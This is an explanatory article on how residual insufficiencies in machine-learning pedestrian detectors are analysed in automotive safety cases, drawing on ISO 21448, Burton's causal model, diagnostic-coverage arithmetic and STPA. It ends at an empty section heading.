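# Root causes of remaining insufficiencies in machine-learning components and their place in the safety case

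## How a learned component can be unsafe without being faulty

A machine-learning component is software whose behaviour comes from training on examples instead of from rules a programmer wrote. Vehicle makers use such components mostly for perception, which means finding lanes, vehicles and people in camera images and other sensor data. Safety engineering for road vehicles developed around hand-written software and the idea that electronics become dangerous when a part breaks or the code contains a mistake.

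A learned component's output can lead to harm even when every chip works and the code has no bug, because training left a weakness in the model or because nobody properly stated what the component should do. Engineers call such a weakness a functional insufficiency. Some of these weaknesses survive development, so a manufacturer has to show in a safety case that the vehicle is acceptably safe despite them. A safety case is a structured argument, with its evidence and assumptions, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated context.

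### A pedestrian detector and its training

An automated vehicle with a forward-facing camera might pass each frame to a trained model that returns a set of boxes, each with a class such as "pedestrian" and a confidence score. If a pedestrian box lies in the vehicle's path, the rest of the system applies the brakes. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes SMIRK, an open demonstrator of such a pedestrian emergency-braking system that runs in a simulator. Its detector belongs to the YOLO ("You Only Look Once") family of neural networks, which process the whole image in a single pass. The network divides the image into a square grid. Each cell predicts a class and proposes boxes around possible objects, with a confidence score for each box. A final step uses the overlap between boxes to remove duplicates.

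The scores can be unstable. Simon Burton, then a safety expert at the car supplier Bosch, gave an example in the University of York's *Zen and the art of safety assurance for machine learning* (2018). A network rates an object as 83% pedestrian in one video frame, then as 26% pedestrian and 67% road sign in the next, although the frames look the same to a human viewer and nothing has broken between them.

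Developers usually build such a detector by supervised training, without anyone writing down a definition of a pedestrian. People label a large collection of images by drawing a box around every pedestrian. A training program then repeatedly runs the images through the model, measures how far the output deviates from the labels, and adjusts the model's weights (the numbers, often millions of them, that determine its output) to reduce the deviation. Developers then test the model on labelled images that they kept out of training.

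Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, cite evidence that rules only partly capture human categories such as "pedestrian", and that people also need examples. A developer can use a partial rule, such as that no pedestrian is taller than nine feet, to filter out some false detections, but no list of such rules amounts to a full specification. Salay and colleagues conclude that functions that depend on such categories may require machine learning.

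A training set is always incomplete, and nothing guarantees that it represents the inputs the vehicle will meet. Dangerous situations are often rarer than ordinary ones, so even a representative set may contain few of them. The model may also overfit by learning incidental details of the training images that do not hold elsewhere. Training does not replace verification, because the model is "correct by construction" only with respect to its own examples. If the test images come from the same collection as the training images, the test will not reveal gaps in that collection, because the test images have the same gaps.

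### Faults, errors and failures

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) provides the standard vocabulary for how systems go wrong. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. A fault can lie dormant for years until some input, called the activation pattern, activates it.

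An ordinary bug in the pedestrian detector shows how a fault can lead to a failure. Suppose a programmer's mistake garbles the box coordinates whenever two pedestrians overlap in the image. The fault stays dormant while the street is empty. When two people cross side by side, wrong coordinates appear in memory, which is an error. Once the detector passes those coordinates to the braking software, the detector has failed, and its failure is a fault at the level of the vehicle. The vehicle may still not fail, because a radar may detect the same people independently, or correct coordinates from the next frame may overwrite the wrong ones before the braking software uses them. Avižienis and colleagues list both redundancy and the system's own behaviour as reasons why an error may never become a failure. Engineers can therefore intervene at each link in the chain. Burton later applied the chain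 to learned components in a causal model.

They define failure relative to the system's purpose rather than its written specification. A system can therefore comply with its specification and still fail, which reveals a fault in the specification, sometimes only through the failure's consequences. On this broad usage, a gap in the training data would also count as a fault. The statement that a component can be unsafe without being faulty thus relies on the narrower meaning of "fault" used in the automotive standards.

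### ISO 26262 and ISO 21448

Two standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) cover different causes of dangerous behaviour. The older, ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), covers hazards from malfunctioning behaviour of electrical and electronic systems. The cause may be a random hardware failure, such as a memory cell that loses its value, or a systematic failure, such as a software bug. Developers who follow the standard derive safety requirements from a hazard analysis, refine them step by step, and check each step against the one above.

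That procedure starts from a complete specification, which a perception function does not have. Some of the prescribed techniques also assume that a person can read the code. Salay and colleagues reviewed the standard's 75 software techniques, 34 of which apply to single software units. Black-box tests work on a trained model unchanged. A walk-through, in which reviewers read the code together, needs adapting, and the rule against using one variable name for several purposes has no counterpart in a neural network.

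ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) addresses the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which is the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards that result from functional insufficiencies. It covers hazards that the function itself causes while working as built. The older standard, ISO 26262, leaves these out because it covers departures from an intended function that is assumed to be safe.

A hazard that arises without a fault requires both an insufficiency and a triggering condition, a specific circumstance in which the insufficiency causes a wrong reaction. In ISO's example, an emergency-braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard. The insufficiency is the perception software's low accuracy, which is present on every drive. The triggering condition is whatever in that scene led to the mistake. An insufficiency and its triggering condition closely resemble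 a dormant fault and its activation pattern.

The same outcome can fall under different standards, depending on its cause. *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, from ASAM, a standards association for vehicle development and testing, gives damage to a camera's sensor as an example of a case that ISO 21448 does not cover. The table sorts five causes of one event according to how ISO itself divides the scope of its standards.

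| Why the vehicle did not brake for the pedestrian | Where the cause belongs |
|---|---|
| The camera's sensor is damaged and returns a corrupt image | ISO 26262 |
| A bug moves the box out of the vehicle's path | ISO 26262 |
| The detector misses a person who stands against a low sun | ISO 21448 |
| The driver foreseeably used the function where it does not belong | ISO 21448 and ISO 26262 |
| An attacker exploited a security hole | ISO/SAE 21434, on cybersecurity |

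The line between the first two rows and the third is partly a convention. ISO concedes that functional insufficiencies could be classed as systematic faults, but keeps them apart because they call for different measures. This is sensible, because a programmer who finds a bug can compare the code with what it should have been, whereas no single line or weight is the wrong one when a component misses a pedestrian. Usage in the literature varies, however. Salay and colleagues, for instance, describe problems in a training set as faults, while a SOTIF engineer would treat them as possible causes of an insufficiency.

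ISO is now revising both standards, but the 2026 working drafts of its *Road vehicles — Functional safety* and *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* leave the division unchanged. A committee draft, ISO's *Earth moving machinery — Safety of the intended functionality*, extends the idea beyond road vehicles, and ISO/PAS 8800 applies it to artificial intelligence in cars.

### Three insufficiencies and what developers can do about them

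ISO divides functional insufficiencies into those of specification and those of performance. A specification insufficiency is a missing, wrong or ambiguous statement of the required safe behaviour or of the conditions of use. Suppose the requirements describe pedestrians as people who stand or walk. The labellers follow the requirements and leave out kneeling people, so the trained detector ignores them. It still passes every test derived from those requirements. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) shows that a phrase like "detect a pedestrian in the road" leaves open which characteristics make something a pedestrian, at what distance and behind how much cover the detector must find one, and how many misses in a row the system can tolerate before it acts unsafely.

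A performance insufficiency is a limit in how well the trained model does its task. Here the requirements and labels both include kneeling people, but the detector still misses those who wear dark clothes at dusk because the training set had few such images. This is an example of poor generalization, which means that the model performs badly on inputs unlike its training examples. The drop from 83% to 26% between two nearly identical frames is an example of poor robustness.

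The developers now collect thousands of images taken at dusk and train the model again. It misses far fewer people but still misses some where headlights glare on a wet road. A weakness that remains after such efforts is called a residual insufficiency. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) states that residual errors inevitably remain in any realistic application. The developers therefore have to show that the remaining errors are rare enough or harmless enough. An acceptance criterion defines "enough" by setting a limit on risk, for example one accident per so many kilometres, derived from traffic statistics. A validation target is a measurable value that the developers must reach as evidence that the criterion is met, such as a given number of hours in an endurance run without hazardous behaviour.

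Both depend on the operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions under which the system is meant to operate, such as city streets by day and at dusk, at up to 50 km/h. Narrowing the ODD is sometimes the easiest remedy. For example, excluding dusk avoids the problems that occur only then, provided that something reliably switches the function off when the light fades.

Collecting the dusk images was a design-time measure, a step before release that removes or reduces an insufficiency. Operation-time measures detect or contain wrong outputs during use. Burton names several: suppressing the output when an input is unlike anything in the training set, running redundant calculations, and checking plausibility, for example by checking that a pedestrian in the centre of one image is still present in an image taken milliseconds later. A measure's diagnostic coverage is the share of a given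 class of errors that it detects. The plausibility check may have high coverage for pedestrians whom the detector finds only intermittently, but it has none for those the detector never finds. Avižienis and colleagues warn that coverage also falls short when channels that engineers assumed would fail independently fail together, as two redundant detectors might if both had learned from the same images.

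A detector can miss a real pedestrian (a false negative) or report one who isn't there (a false positive). Recall is the share of real pedestrians that the detector finds, so if it finds 980 of the 1,000 pedestrians in the test images, its recall is 98%. Developers can usually raise recall by accepting boxes with lower confidence scores, but this also increases false positives, and braking hard for a shadow can cause a rear-end collision. Choosing the balance is a safety decision, even when it looks like tuning. Borg and colleagues learned from SMIRK that the formula for picking the best model encodes such trade-offs, so the whole team has to agree on it.

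### What a safety case contains, and why a test score is not one

A safety case begins with a claim, a statement that is either true or false. Evidence, such as test results and analyses, supports the claim, and the argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim. Context fixes the conditions to which the claim applies. Assumptions are what the argument takes as true without proving it. For the pedestrian detector, a very small part of a safety case might run as follows:

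- Claim: on city streets by day and at dusk, at up to 50 km/h, missed detections cause the vehicle to hit pedestrians no more often than the acceptance criterion allows.
- Argument: only a run of more than five missed frames can delay braking dangerously, and such runs are rare enough, assuming that the test drives match the streets and light of real use.
- Evidence: counts of such runs in recorded crossings, by light condition, and braking tests with gaps of up to five frames.

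The context here is the streets, the light and the speed. Someone who doubts the conclusion can see which part to attack.

Two detectors with the same 99% recall can differ in how safe they are. Suppose each is tested on 1,000 pedestrians who cross the road in view of the camera for 100 frames, and each misses 1,000 of the 100,000 appearances. The first misses one frame in every crossing, and a simple plausibility check fills the gap. The second detects 990 people in every frame and never detects the other ten, so its vehicle does not brake for them. This is why Burton wants safety requirements to limit how errors are distributed, for instance by setting a maximum number of successive errors, as well as their average rate.

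The score also depends on the mix of test images. If recall is 99.5% by day and 90% at dusk, a test set with 5% dusk images gives an overall recall of about 99%. In a delivery fleet that meets 40% of its pedestrians at dusk, the same model has a recall of 95.7%, and its share of missed pedestrians is more than four times as high. Burton notes that nobody can fully describe the distribution of inputs for a system as complex as an automated vehicle, so any measured failure rate only approximates the rate in use.

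A recall figure also does not count the kneeling man, since nobody labelled him as a pedestrian. It measures only the detector, but harm depends on what the vehicle then does. Many safety violations do not show up in tests of the model alone, so Borg and colleagues also tested SMIRK's braking in the simulator. Their safety case follows a University of York method that calls for 34 items of evidence and documentation, and they found that even a deliberately minimal ODD led to a large safety case.

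## From root cause to hazard: the causal model

A manufacturer that cannot rest its safety case on a test score needs another way to organise the argument. Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann (2017), in *Making the Case for Safety of Machine Learning in Highly Automated Driving*, proposed to organise it by the causes of functional insufficiencies. Their example was a neural network that finds objects in camera images for a collision-avoidance system. The top claim was that the residual risk from functional insufficiencies in this network is acceptable. Five narrower claims supported it, each of them a known cause turned into its opposite:

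- The training data reflect the environment in which the vehicle will drive, including its rare and dangerous situations.
- The network copes with distributional shift, meaning a change over time in the inputs it receives. Clothing and vehicles change their look, and drivers may behave differently once automated vehicles share the road.
- The network behaves uniformly across critical situations. Adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that a person hardly notices but the network's answer flips, are evidence against this.
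- The network tolerates differences between the equipment used for training and the equipment in the vehicle, such as another image filter.
- The network tolerates changes to the vehicle around it, such as a new lens or a camera mounted higher up.

Each claim is more useful than a bare score because it points to its own remedy and evidence. A developer who doubts the claim about camera height can mount the camera higher and test again. But the list does not connect any cause to a rate of accidents, so nobody can tell from it how much a gap in the training data matters, or whether a check elsewhere in the vehicle makes up for it. Burton's 2022 causal model supplies that connection.

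### The chain, step by step

Burton started from the chain of fault, error and failure that Avižienis and colleagues had defined, and adapted it to components that learn. Suppose that a company collected its training images during a dry summer. The steps from there to a dangerous situation could be these:

1. Root cause: the training set contains almost no people with umbrellas.
2. Insufficiency: the trained model is poor at recognising people whose head and shoulders are hidden.
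3. Triggering condition: it rains, and a woman crosses with her umbrella tilted towards the car.
4. Model error: the detector returns no box for her.
5. Failed containment: the check across successive frames has no earlier detection to compare with, and the software that compares camera and radar discards her weak radar echo.
6. Hazard: the vehicle keeps its speed while she is in its path.

The hazard is still not harm, because she may step back in time.

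Burton distinguishes the trained model from the machine-learning system, which consists of the model plus the checks around it. A wrong output is an error of the model and becomes a failure of the system only if the checks don't stop it. Design-time measures remove root causes or reduce insufficiencies near the start of the causal chain, while operation-time measures act at the containment step, so the two need different evidence.

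The layout comes from earlier work on complex systems by Burton, McDermid and colleagues, *Safety, Complexity, and Automated Driving* (2021). Their model traces a path from the causes of complexity through its consequences to the failure of a whole system, with controls at design time and during operation. It also includes exacerbating factors, which amplify the consequences or weaken the controls. For a pedestrian detector, the rarity of dangerous scenes is an exacerbating factor because it makes a balanced training set harder to collect, though it does not cause any particular missed detection.

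Engineers can follow the chain in either direction. An inductive analysis starts from a possible cause and works forward to its possible effects. The traditional inductive method is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which engineers list the ways each part can fail and trace the effects. A deductive analysis starts from a failure found in testing and works back to its cause. Burton recommends using both. Inductive analysis misses causes that nobody thought of, while deductive analysis can begin only after a failure has occurred.

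### The safety contract

The chain needs a definition of failure at its end. Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, wrote it as a contract between the learned component and the rest of the vehicle:

For every input i: if A(i) holds, then G(i, M(i)) holds.

Here M(i) is the model's output for input i. A stands for the assumptions, for instance that the lens is clean and the pedestrian is within 60 metres. G is the guarantee, the safety property the output must have. In Burton's 2022 example, G requires the function to detect each pedestrian within a critical range well enough, over any sequence of N images, for the vehicle to avoid a collision.

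The value of N has to come from the vehicle rather than the network. At 50 km/h a car covers almost 14 metres per second, so at 30 images per second it travels about 2.3 metres during a gap of five images. Whether that is acceptable depends on the brakes and on the distance at which the detector first finds people.

Evidence about the component alone cannot show that the contract's assumptions hold or that its guarantee is adequate. The component can fulfil its contract while dirt covers the lens, because the contract guarantees nothing in that case. The guarantee may also be too weak, so that the vehicle hits somebody even though the detector met it. Burton and his co-authors therefore leave both questions to the safety argument for the whole vehicle.

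Taken literally, a single bad output anywhere breaks the contract, and no realistic perception model could meet it. The useful version is probabilistic. Let p(i) be how often input i occurs in the operational design domain, as a share of all inputs that satisfy the assumptions. The failure rate λ is then

λ = the sum of p(i) over all inputs i for which A(i) holds but G(i, M(i)) does not.

Burton writes the acceptance criterion AC as a minimum probability of success, so the system is acceptable if 1 − λ ≥ AC. A limit of 50 failures per million encounters corresponds to an AC of 0.99995.

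Suppose that one encounter in 10,000 is with a wheelchair user, and that the detector misses half of them. Even though p(i) gives these encounters little weight, the misses add 50 failures per million, which uses up the whole limit. A test set without wheelchair users would not reveal any of these failures. The weighting can also hide a high failure rate in a rare group. If wheelchair users made up one encounter in 100,000, the same detector would add only five failures per million and could pass, although every wheelchair user would still face a 50% chance of being missed. A developer who finds that unacceptable needs a separate contract for this group, with its own limit.

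Reliability engineers call the distribution p the operational profile. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) introduces a reliability model for classifiers that combines this profile with robustness evidence. The combination makes sense because the profile describes which inputs will occur, and robustness evidence helps show how the classifier behaves near tested inputs.

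### Why the measured failure rate is only a proxy

Nobody can calculate λ. It would take the frequency of every possible input, and the right answer for each one. Testers instead take a sample S, measure some quantity E on it, such as the share of tests passed, and compare the result with a validation target VT. The inference they want to draw is:

E(S, M) ≥ VT ⇒ 1 − λ ≥ AC

The arrow stands for induction, not proof. Burton calls the step from the evidence to the actual performance a "leap of faith" and sees the task of safety assurance as making that leap as small as possible.

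In their 2019 paper, Burton and colleagues set out the conditions under which it is reasonable to infer from test results that a component fulfils its contract. The sample must be able to expose the faults that matter, and it must represent the inputs of real use. The measured quantity must correlate with fulfilment of the contract, and the result must extend to untested inputs, even where the root cause of a failure is unknown. Ordinary test sets do poorly on several of these conditions. They share the gaps of the training data, contain few dangerous situations and seldom expose poor robustness. Even a perfectly representative sample is finite, so the results are also subject to sampling error.

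An experiment in the same paper shows how a score can hide a weakness. The researchers trained SqueezeNet, a small image-recognition network, on CityPersons, a collection of street scenes with labelled pedestrians. They then looked for feature maps (intermediate outputs that respond to particular visual patterns) that reacted to the lower half of the body. In 383 images from Munich, they covered the lower half of every pedestrian the network had detected. Ten feature maps were active for 80 to 85% of the pedestrians before the masking and for only 5 to 25% afterwards.

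So the network had learned to use people's legs to detect them. It could still score well on a test set in which few pedestrians stand behind prams or parked cars, and the score would not reveal this reliance. The experiment measured internal activity, so it does not establish how many people the network would miss. In the researchers' example image, the network still detected a woman whose lower half was covered. The researchers had found a plausible insufficiency and a likely triggering condition, so they knew where to test next.

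### Four categories of evidence

Because no single measurement can carry the inference, Burton sorts the evidence into four categories.

The first piece of evidence is the measured failure rate, the only evidence in the same units as the acceptance criterion. If the detector fails in 30 of a million representative encounters, that rate is a direct estimate of λ. As described above, however, the estimate depends on the sample, and a network's behaviour can change abruptly between two inputs that look alike.

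Evidence about the model's properties helps analysts judge whether the measured rate will hold elsewhere. One such property is how errors are distributed over the inputs. Another is whether the model copes with every relevant class of conditions, which testers can examine by working through a structured description of the operating domain and searching for corner cases. A third is robustness, which analysts measure as how much they can alter an image before the output becomes wrong. A verified lower bound means that no smaller alteration to that image can cause an error. This is strong evidence about slight variations of that image but provides none about other kinds of scene. Burton is more reserved about methods for inspecting the network's internals, such as heat maps of the pixels that influenced a decision. These methods may raise confidence in other results but do not necessarily measure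 anything that leads to errors.

Operation-time measures are part of the inference because the acceptance criterion applies to the system and not to the model alone. The evidence for them is diagnostic coverage, which Burton requires separately for each class of error. Some of these measures make the requirement on the detector easier to meet without catching any errors. For example, a vehicle that slows down in heavy rain can tolerate longer gaps in detection.

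Burton's full condition combines these categories. For every relevant property or class of error k, the evidence must reach its target, E_k ≥ VT_k, and the operation-time measures must reach the required diagnostic coverage, OT_k ≥ DC_k. If all of these hold, the developers infer that 1 − λ ≥ AC.

This condition has no separate term for design-time measures. Developers use them when the other evidence falls short. For example, they may narrow the operating domain, choose another learning technique, tighten the criteria for training data or change the network's architecture. They then have to demonstrate the benefit with new measurements. A record that the team collected 50,000 rainy images becomes evidence of safety only once the new model makes fewer errors in rain. Developers repeat this cycle of measuring and improving until the argument is convincing.

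The condition gives no way to derive the individual targets from the acceptance criterion, and it supports the conclusion only if the classes k cover all the errors that matter. Burton acknowledges the first difficulty. In his view, safety engineers had described processes and argument structures without defining in detail what evidence these need, while machine-learning researchers had improved individual metrics without showing that a better value makes a system safer. He asks researchers who propose a method to show that it both measures the property and reduces safety-related failures.

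### Three rows from the pedestrian example

Burton applies the model to a pedestrian detector in a table that links each class of error to an insufficiency, a cause and possible measures. Three of its rows, slightly reworded here, differ in where the developer can intervene.

| Error | Insufficiency | Cause | Design-time measure | Operation-time measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed pedestrian | Poor generalization | Under-specification and limited human oversight | Balanced training set | Comparison with other sensors |
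| Wrong class | Unreliable confidence values | Uncalibrated scores | Temperature scaling | None |
| False detection | Poor generalization | Distributional shift | None | Out-of-distribution detection |

The network misses the pedestrian because nobody fully specified what a pedestrian can look like, and because people can check only a small part of the data a network learns from. Developers respond by balancing the training set. They describe the operating domain by features such as light, weather, posture and clothing, and count how many combinations of these features appear in the data. This metric measures only the data, so a high value does not guarantee that the model learned from the examples. During operation, radar or lidar (which measures distance with laser light) can detect something standing where the camera detected nobody. The metric for this check is diagnostic coverage.

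The wrong-class row is the one in the table without an operation-time measure. A classifier usually converts its raw outputs into confidence scores that add up to 100%, and these scores are often too high. The model may classify a pedestrian as a road sign with 97% confidence, although only 80% of its predictions at that confidence are right. Temperature scaling corrects this by dividing all the raw outputs by one number, which developers choose using labelled data. The highest-scoring class stays the same, so the model makes as many mistakes as before, but fewer of them have high confidence. The matching metrics therefore count how many wrong and how many right answers remain above a confidence threshold. An overconfident mistake that remains after calibration is hard to catch, because a check that relies on the model's confidence will accept it. Without an operation-time measure, the diagnostic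 coverage is zero and every remaining error counts in full against the limit.

In the case of distributional shift, the developer cannot collect the missing training images in advance because they would show things that do not exist yet. If life-size moving figures appear on advertising screens two years after release, the detector may classify them as people and the car may brake for them. The remaining option is to recognise during operation that an input is unlike the training data, and to respond safely. If the system simply discards bounding boxes in unfamiliar scenes to avoid false detections, it will sometimes miss a real person in an unusual costume.

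Burton therefore describes safety assurance as an optimisation across conflicting properties. If later checks reliably filter out false detections, developers can let the model produce more of them so that it misses fewer people. If no check exists for a class of error, developers have to rely on training alone to reduce it.

### A calculation with diagnostic coverage

A small example with invented numbers shows how the parts fit together. An encounter is one pedestrian crossing the vehicle's path. An error is an encounter in which the model's output would keep the vehicle from braking in time if no further check caught it. The limit is 50 uncaught errors per million encounters.

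| Class of error | Operation-time measure | Errors per million | Diagnostic coverage | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People of unusual appearance | Comparison with radar | 200 | 0.90 | 20 |
| Gaps in detection | Tracking across frames | 1,000 | 0.99 | 10 |
| Scenes unlike the training data | Out-of-distribution detection | 50 | 0.50 | 25 |
| Total | | 1,250 | | 55 |

In each class, the number of remaining errors is the number of model errors multiplied by one minus the coverage. The total of 55 exceeds the limit. Unfamiliar scenes have the fewest model errors but contribute the most to this total, which a developer who looked only at the model would not expect. If a better detector for unfamiliar scenes raises their coverage from 0.5 to 0.7, 15 errors remain in that class and the total falls to 45. Reducing the model's errors in unfamiliar scenes from 50 to 30 would have the same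 effect if coverage stayed at 0.5.

The system now passes, but only narrowly, and the margin depends heavily on the tracking check's 99% catch rate, the figure that looks safest. If the check catches 98% of the gaps instead, 20 errors remain in that class and the total is back at 55. Testers need far more data to tell 99% from 98% than to tell 70% from 50%.

The sum also depends on the list being complete. A fourth class that nobody thought of, with ten errors per million and no check to catch them, would bring the total back to 55.

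### How the coverage figures can mislead

Diagnostic coverage counts only the cases in which the model has failed, so a detection rate measured on all pedestrians can overstate it. Suppose the engineers took the 0.90 for radar from a trial in which the radar found 90% of all pedestrians. The people the camera misses are not a random sample of pedestrians. Many may be small children half hidden by parked cars, who are difficult for radar to detect too. If the radar finds only 60% of the people the camera misses, 80 errors remain in the class instead of 20. The total rises from 45 to 105, more than twice the limit, even though the camera and the radar each perform as they did in their separate tests.

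Coverage can also be wrong because the errors used to measure it were unrepresentative. Suppose the engineers measured the tracking check's coverage of 0.99 on dry roads, where gaps in detection are short. In rain the gaps last longer, and the check catches only 95% of them. If half of all gaps in actual use occur in rain, the coverage is 0.97, which leaves 30 errors instead of 10 and raises the total to 65.

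Retraining the model can invalidate a coverage figure that was correct when measured. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, demonstrated this in CARLA, a driving simulator. A neural network drove the car, and a separate monitor without machine learning used lidar to trigger emergency braking. The researchers saved the network at five stages of training and ran each version through 2,400 scenarios without the monitor. They then replayed the recorded trips with the monitor active to see which crashes it would have prevented.

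Between the second and fifth versions, the network's own crash rate in the default traffic fell from 0.50 to 0.29 per kilometre, but the monitor's coverage also fell, from 0.76 to 0.57. The later version had learned to avoid many of the situations that the monitor could handle, and a larger share of the remaining ones were too hard for the monitor. With the monitor active, the crash rate rose slightly, from 0.120 to 0.125. In traffic with twice as many vehicles, the later version crashed 26% less often than the earlier one when neither had the monitor, but 18% more often when both did. An engineer who had kept using the old coverage would have predicted an average of 0.107 crashes per kilometre for the later version across all traffic settings, 39% below the 0.174 found in simulation.

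Terrosi and colleagues do not present these rates as typical of real cars. Their simulated car drove very poorly, and in their set-up the monitor could prevent crashes but not cause them. The experiment shows that the effect can occur, which is enough to rule out the popular shortcut of assessing a simple monitor once and then updating the network freely. In the invented example, a team that retrains its detector to reduce the 50 errors in unfamiliar scenes has to measure all three coverage figures again.

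### The objection from systems theory

Some safety engineers reject the idea of a causal chain. Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method that treats safety as a control problem. The *STPA Handbook* starts from the premise that accidents can result from unsafe interactions between components "none of which may have failed". Analysts first define the losses and hazards they want to prevent. They then draw the system as a set of control loops, in which each controller acts on its model of the situation and receives feedback. Next, they look for unsafe control actions. An action can be unsafe because it is missing, because it is harmful in the circumstances, because it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order, or because it stops too soon or lasts too long. Finally, they work out how each unsafe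 action could occur.

*A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) illustrates the point with the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a reactor after maintenance. A liquid they used to warm it up reacted unexpectedly with the catalyst and produced gas. An automatic protection system closed the outlet to the flare, as designed, to keep liquid out of the flare. This also trapped the gas, and the pressure rose until the reactor burst, even though no physical safety device had failed up to then.

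A comparable case in automated driving occurred in 2018, when an Uber test vehicle killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Burton and colleagues describe how the software changed its classification of her several times and restarted its prediction of her path each time. The designers had suppressed emergency braking in the last moments to avoid braking for false detections, assuming that an attentive safety driver would take over. The driver was looking at a phone, and the car's factory-fitted emergency braking was switched off to keep it from interfering with the system under test. The company's decisions had weakened several containment measures at once, so a list of detector errors with a coverage figure for each would hardly have predicted how these events combined, even though one can arrange them as a chain afterwards.

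The experiment with the simulated car also supports the objection. The network improved and the monitor did not change, but the vehicle became less safe because of the relation between the network and the monitor.

The two approaches are less opposed than they appear, which partly answers the objection. Leveson writes that the newer accident model includes the chain of failures and extends it. Burton and colleagues concede that the dependencies in a complex system are subtler than cause and effect, and that they drew a simple path for ease of explanation. They also place management and regulation alongside the technical layer, so a root cause can be a poor decision about supervising safety drivers.

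The safety contract is a practical way to join the approaches, because interactions can enter it as assumptions and guarantees. In an STPA of the braking loop, analysts would look for what could make the brake command come too late. One cause is that the software loses track of a person's movement whenever her classification changes. The contract can then include a guarantee that the predicted path persists through a change of class, and testers can measure how often the system violates it. Similarly, the engineers at Moerdijk assumed that the catalyst did not react with the warming liquid. This had been true of an earlier catalyst, but nobody repeated the test after the catalyst's composition changed.

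*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with machine learning, and found that all but two modelled only the system in operation. An analyst who studies only the driving vehicle can discover that a late detection is dangerous, but not that the training images came from a dry summer. The paper therefore proposes DeepSTPA, which adds control loops for data preparation, training and the other stages of development, and divides the network into its layers. Qi and colleagues tried it on an emergency-braking system that had learned by trial and error. Their comparison with ordinary STPA focuses on how much more of the system the extended diagrams include. The wider coverage makes it plausible that analysts will find more root causes, but does not yet show that they prevent more accidents.

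Whether to quantify risk remains disputed. According to *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), FMEA examines a system part by part and leaves the user to imagine the interactions, whereas STPA models the interactions but does not address the likelihood of failures. Leveson defines risk by how well the controls enforce the safety constraints, not by probability and severity. An analysis based on that definition cannot show that a vehicle stays below 50 uncaught errors per million encounters, as a manufacturer with a quantitative acceptance criterion must. Burton's model can produce such a figure, but only for the errors and interactions written into the contract. It makes sense to do the STPA first, because the calculated total leaves out any interaction the analysts overlook, however often it occurs on the road.

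## How the safety argument is built and where its uncertainty comes from

The total of 45 uncaught errors per million encounters is reliable only if the engineers' list of error classes is complete and their coverage figures hold on the road, and the engineers may not be certain of either. This lack of knowledge about whether a safety case is complete and valid is called assurance uncertainty. In *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, Burton and Herd argue that it has the same origin as the insufficiencies themselves. Complexity in the task, the data and the model makes a component more likely to fail and makes the evidence about those failures less reliable.

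### The semantic gap

An engineer who specifies a braking function intends, for example, that the car should not hit people, and writes requirements to capture that intention. The semantic gap is the difference between the intended and specified behaviour. It arises when people's intentions for a system are more varied than what they wrote down.

Hand-written software has the same problem. Hawkins, Habli and Kelly, in *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance*, describe Lufthansa Flight 2904, which landed in heavy rain at Warsaw in 1993. The designers wanted to prevent the spoilers and thrust reversers, which slow the aircraft on the runway, from deploying in the air. The software therefore released the spoilers only if each main landing gear carried more than 12 tons or the wheels turned faster than 72 knots. It released the reversers only if the weight condition held. The aircraft touched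 down banked to one side, so only one gear carried weight, and its wheel slid on the water instead of spinning up. The software met its requirements by blocking both systems. The aircraft hit an embankment beyond the runway, and two of the 70 people on board died.

Investigators could at least compare the two conditions with the intention, because somebody had written the conditions down. In a pedestrian detector, by contrast, developers specify much of the behaviour through the training images. In a lecture on *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, Burton called the result a "specification paradox". Developers use machine learning because they cannot specify the behaviour they want, yet in the safety case they must state the conditions under which that behaviour is safe. If they try to resolve this by adding more data from the same collection, they only repeat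 the original choice of examples.

Burton and Herd attribute the gap to three things: an unpredictable environment, a complicated system that interacts with people and other machines, and the transfer of decisions from a person to the system. The last is easy to underestimate because human drivers use judgment that nobody had to write into a requirements document. For example, a driver who sees a ball roll into the road slows down for the child who may follow.

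### How complexity affects both the model and the evidence

When the operating domain is varied, the requirements are likely to omit something. Testers also cannot tell whether their test set covers the domain, because they would need a complete description of the domain to check the test set against.

Flawed data cause a similar problem in both training and testing. Because the labels left out kneeling people, the model learned to ignore them, and the test counted its failure to detect them as correct. A better model that detected kneeling people would score worse, because each of those detections would count as false.

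A model that is too simple for its task fails to capture relationships that matter, and one that is too complex overfits. Finding people in street scenes is hard enough to need a very large network, and nobody can read the cause of an error from its millions of weights. If the retrained network detects a pedestrian it previously missed, the team may not know whether retraining removed the cause of the error or only moved the error to other images.

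The economist Frank Knight distinguished decisions under risk, where the probabilities of the possible outcomes are known, from decisions under uncertainty, where they are not. Burton and Herd describe safety assurance as an effort to make decisions under risk rather than uncertainty. A manufacturer that compares a failure rate with an acceptance criterion acts as though it already knows the probabilities. The assurance gap is the difference between its estimated failure rate and the rate that will occur in use.

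### The five claims of the argument

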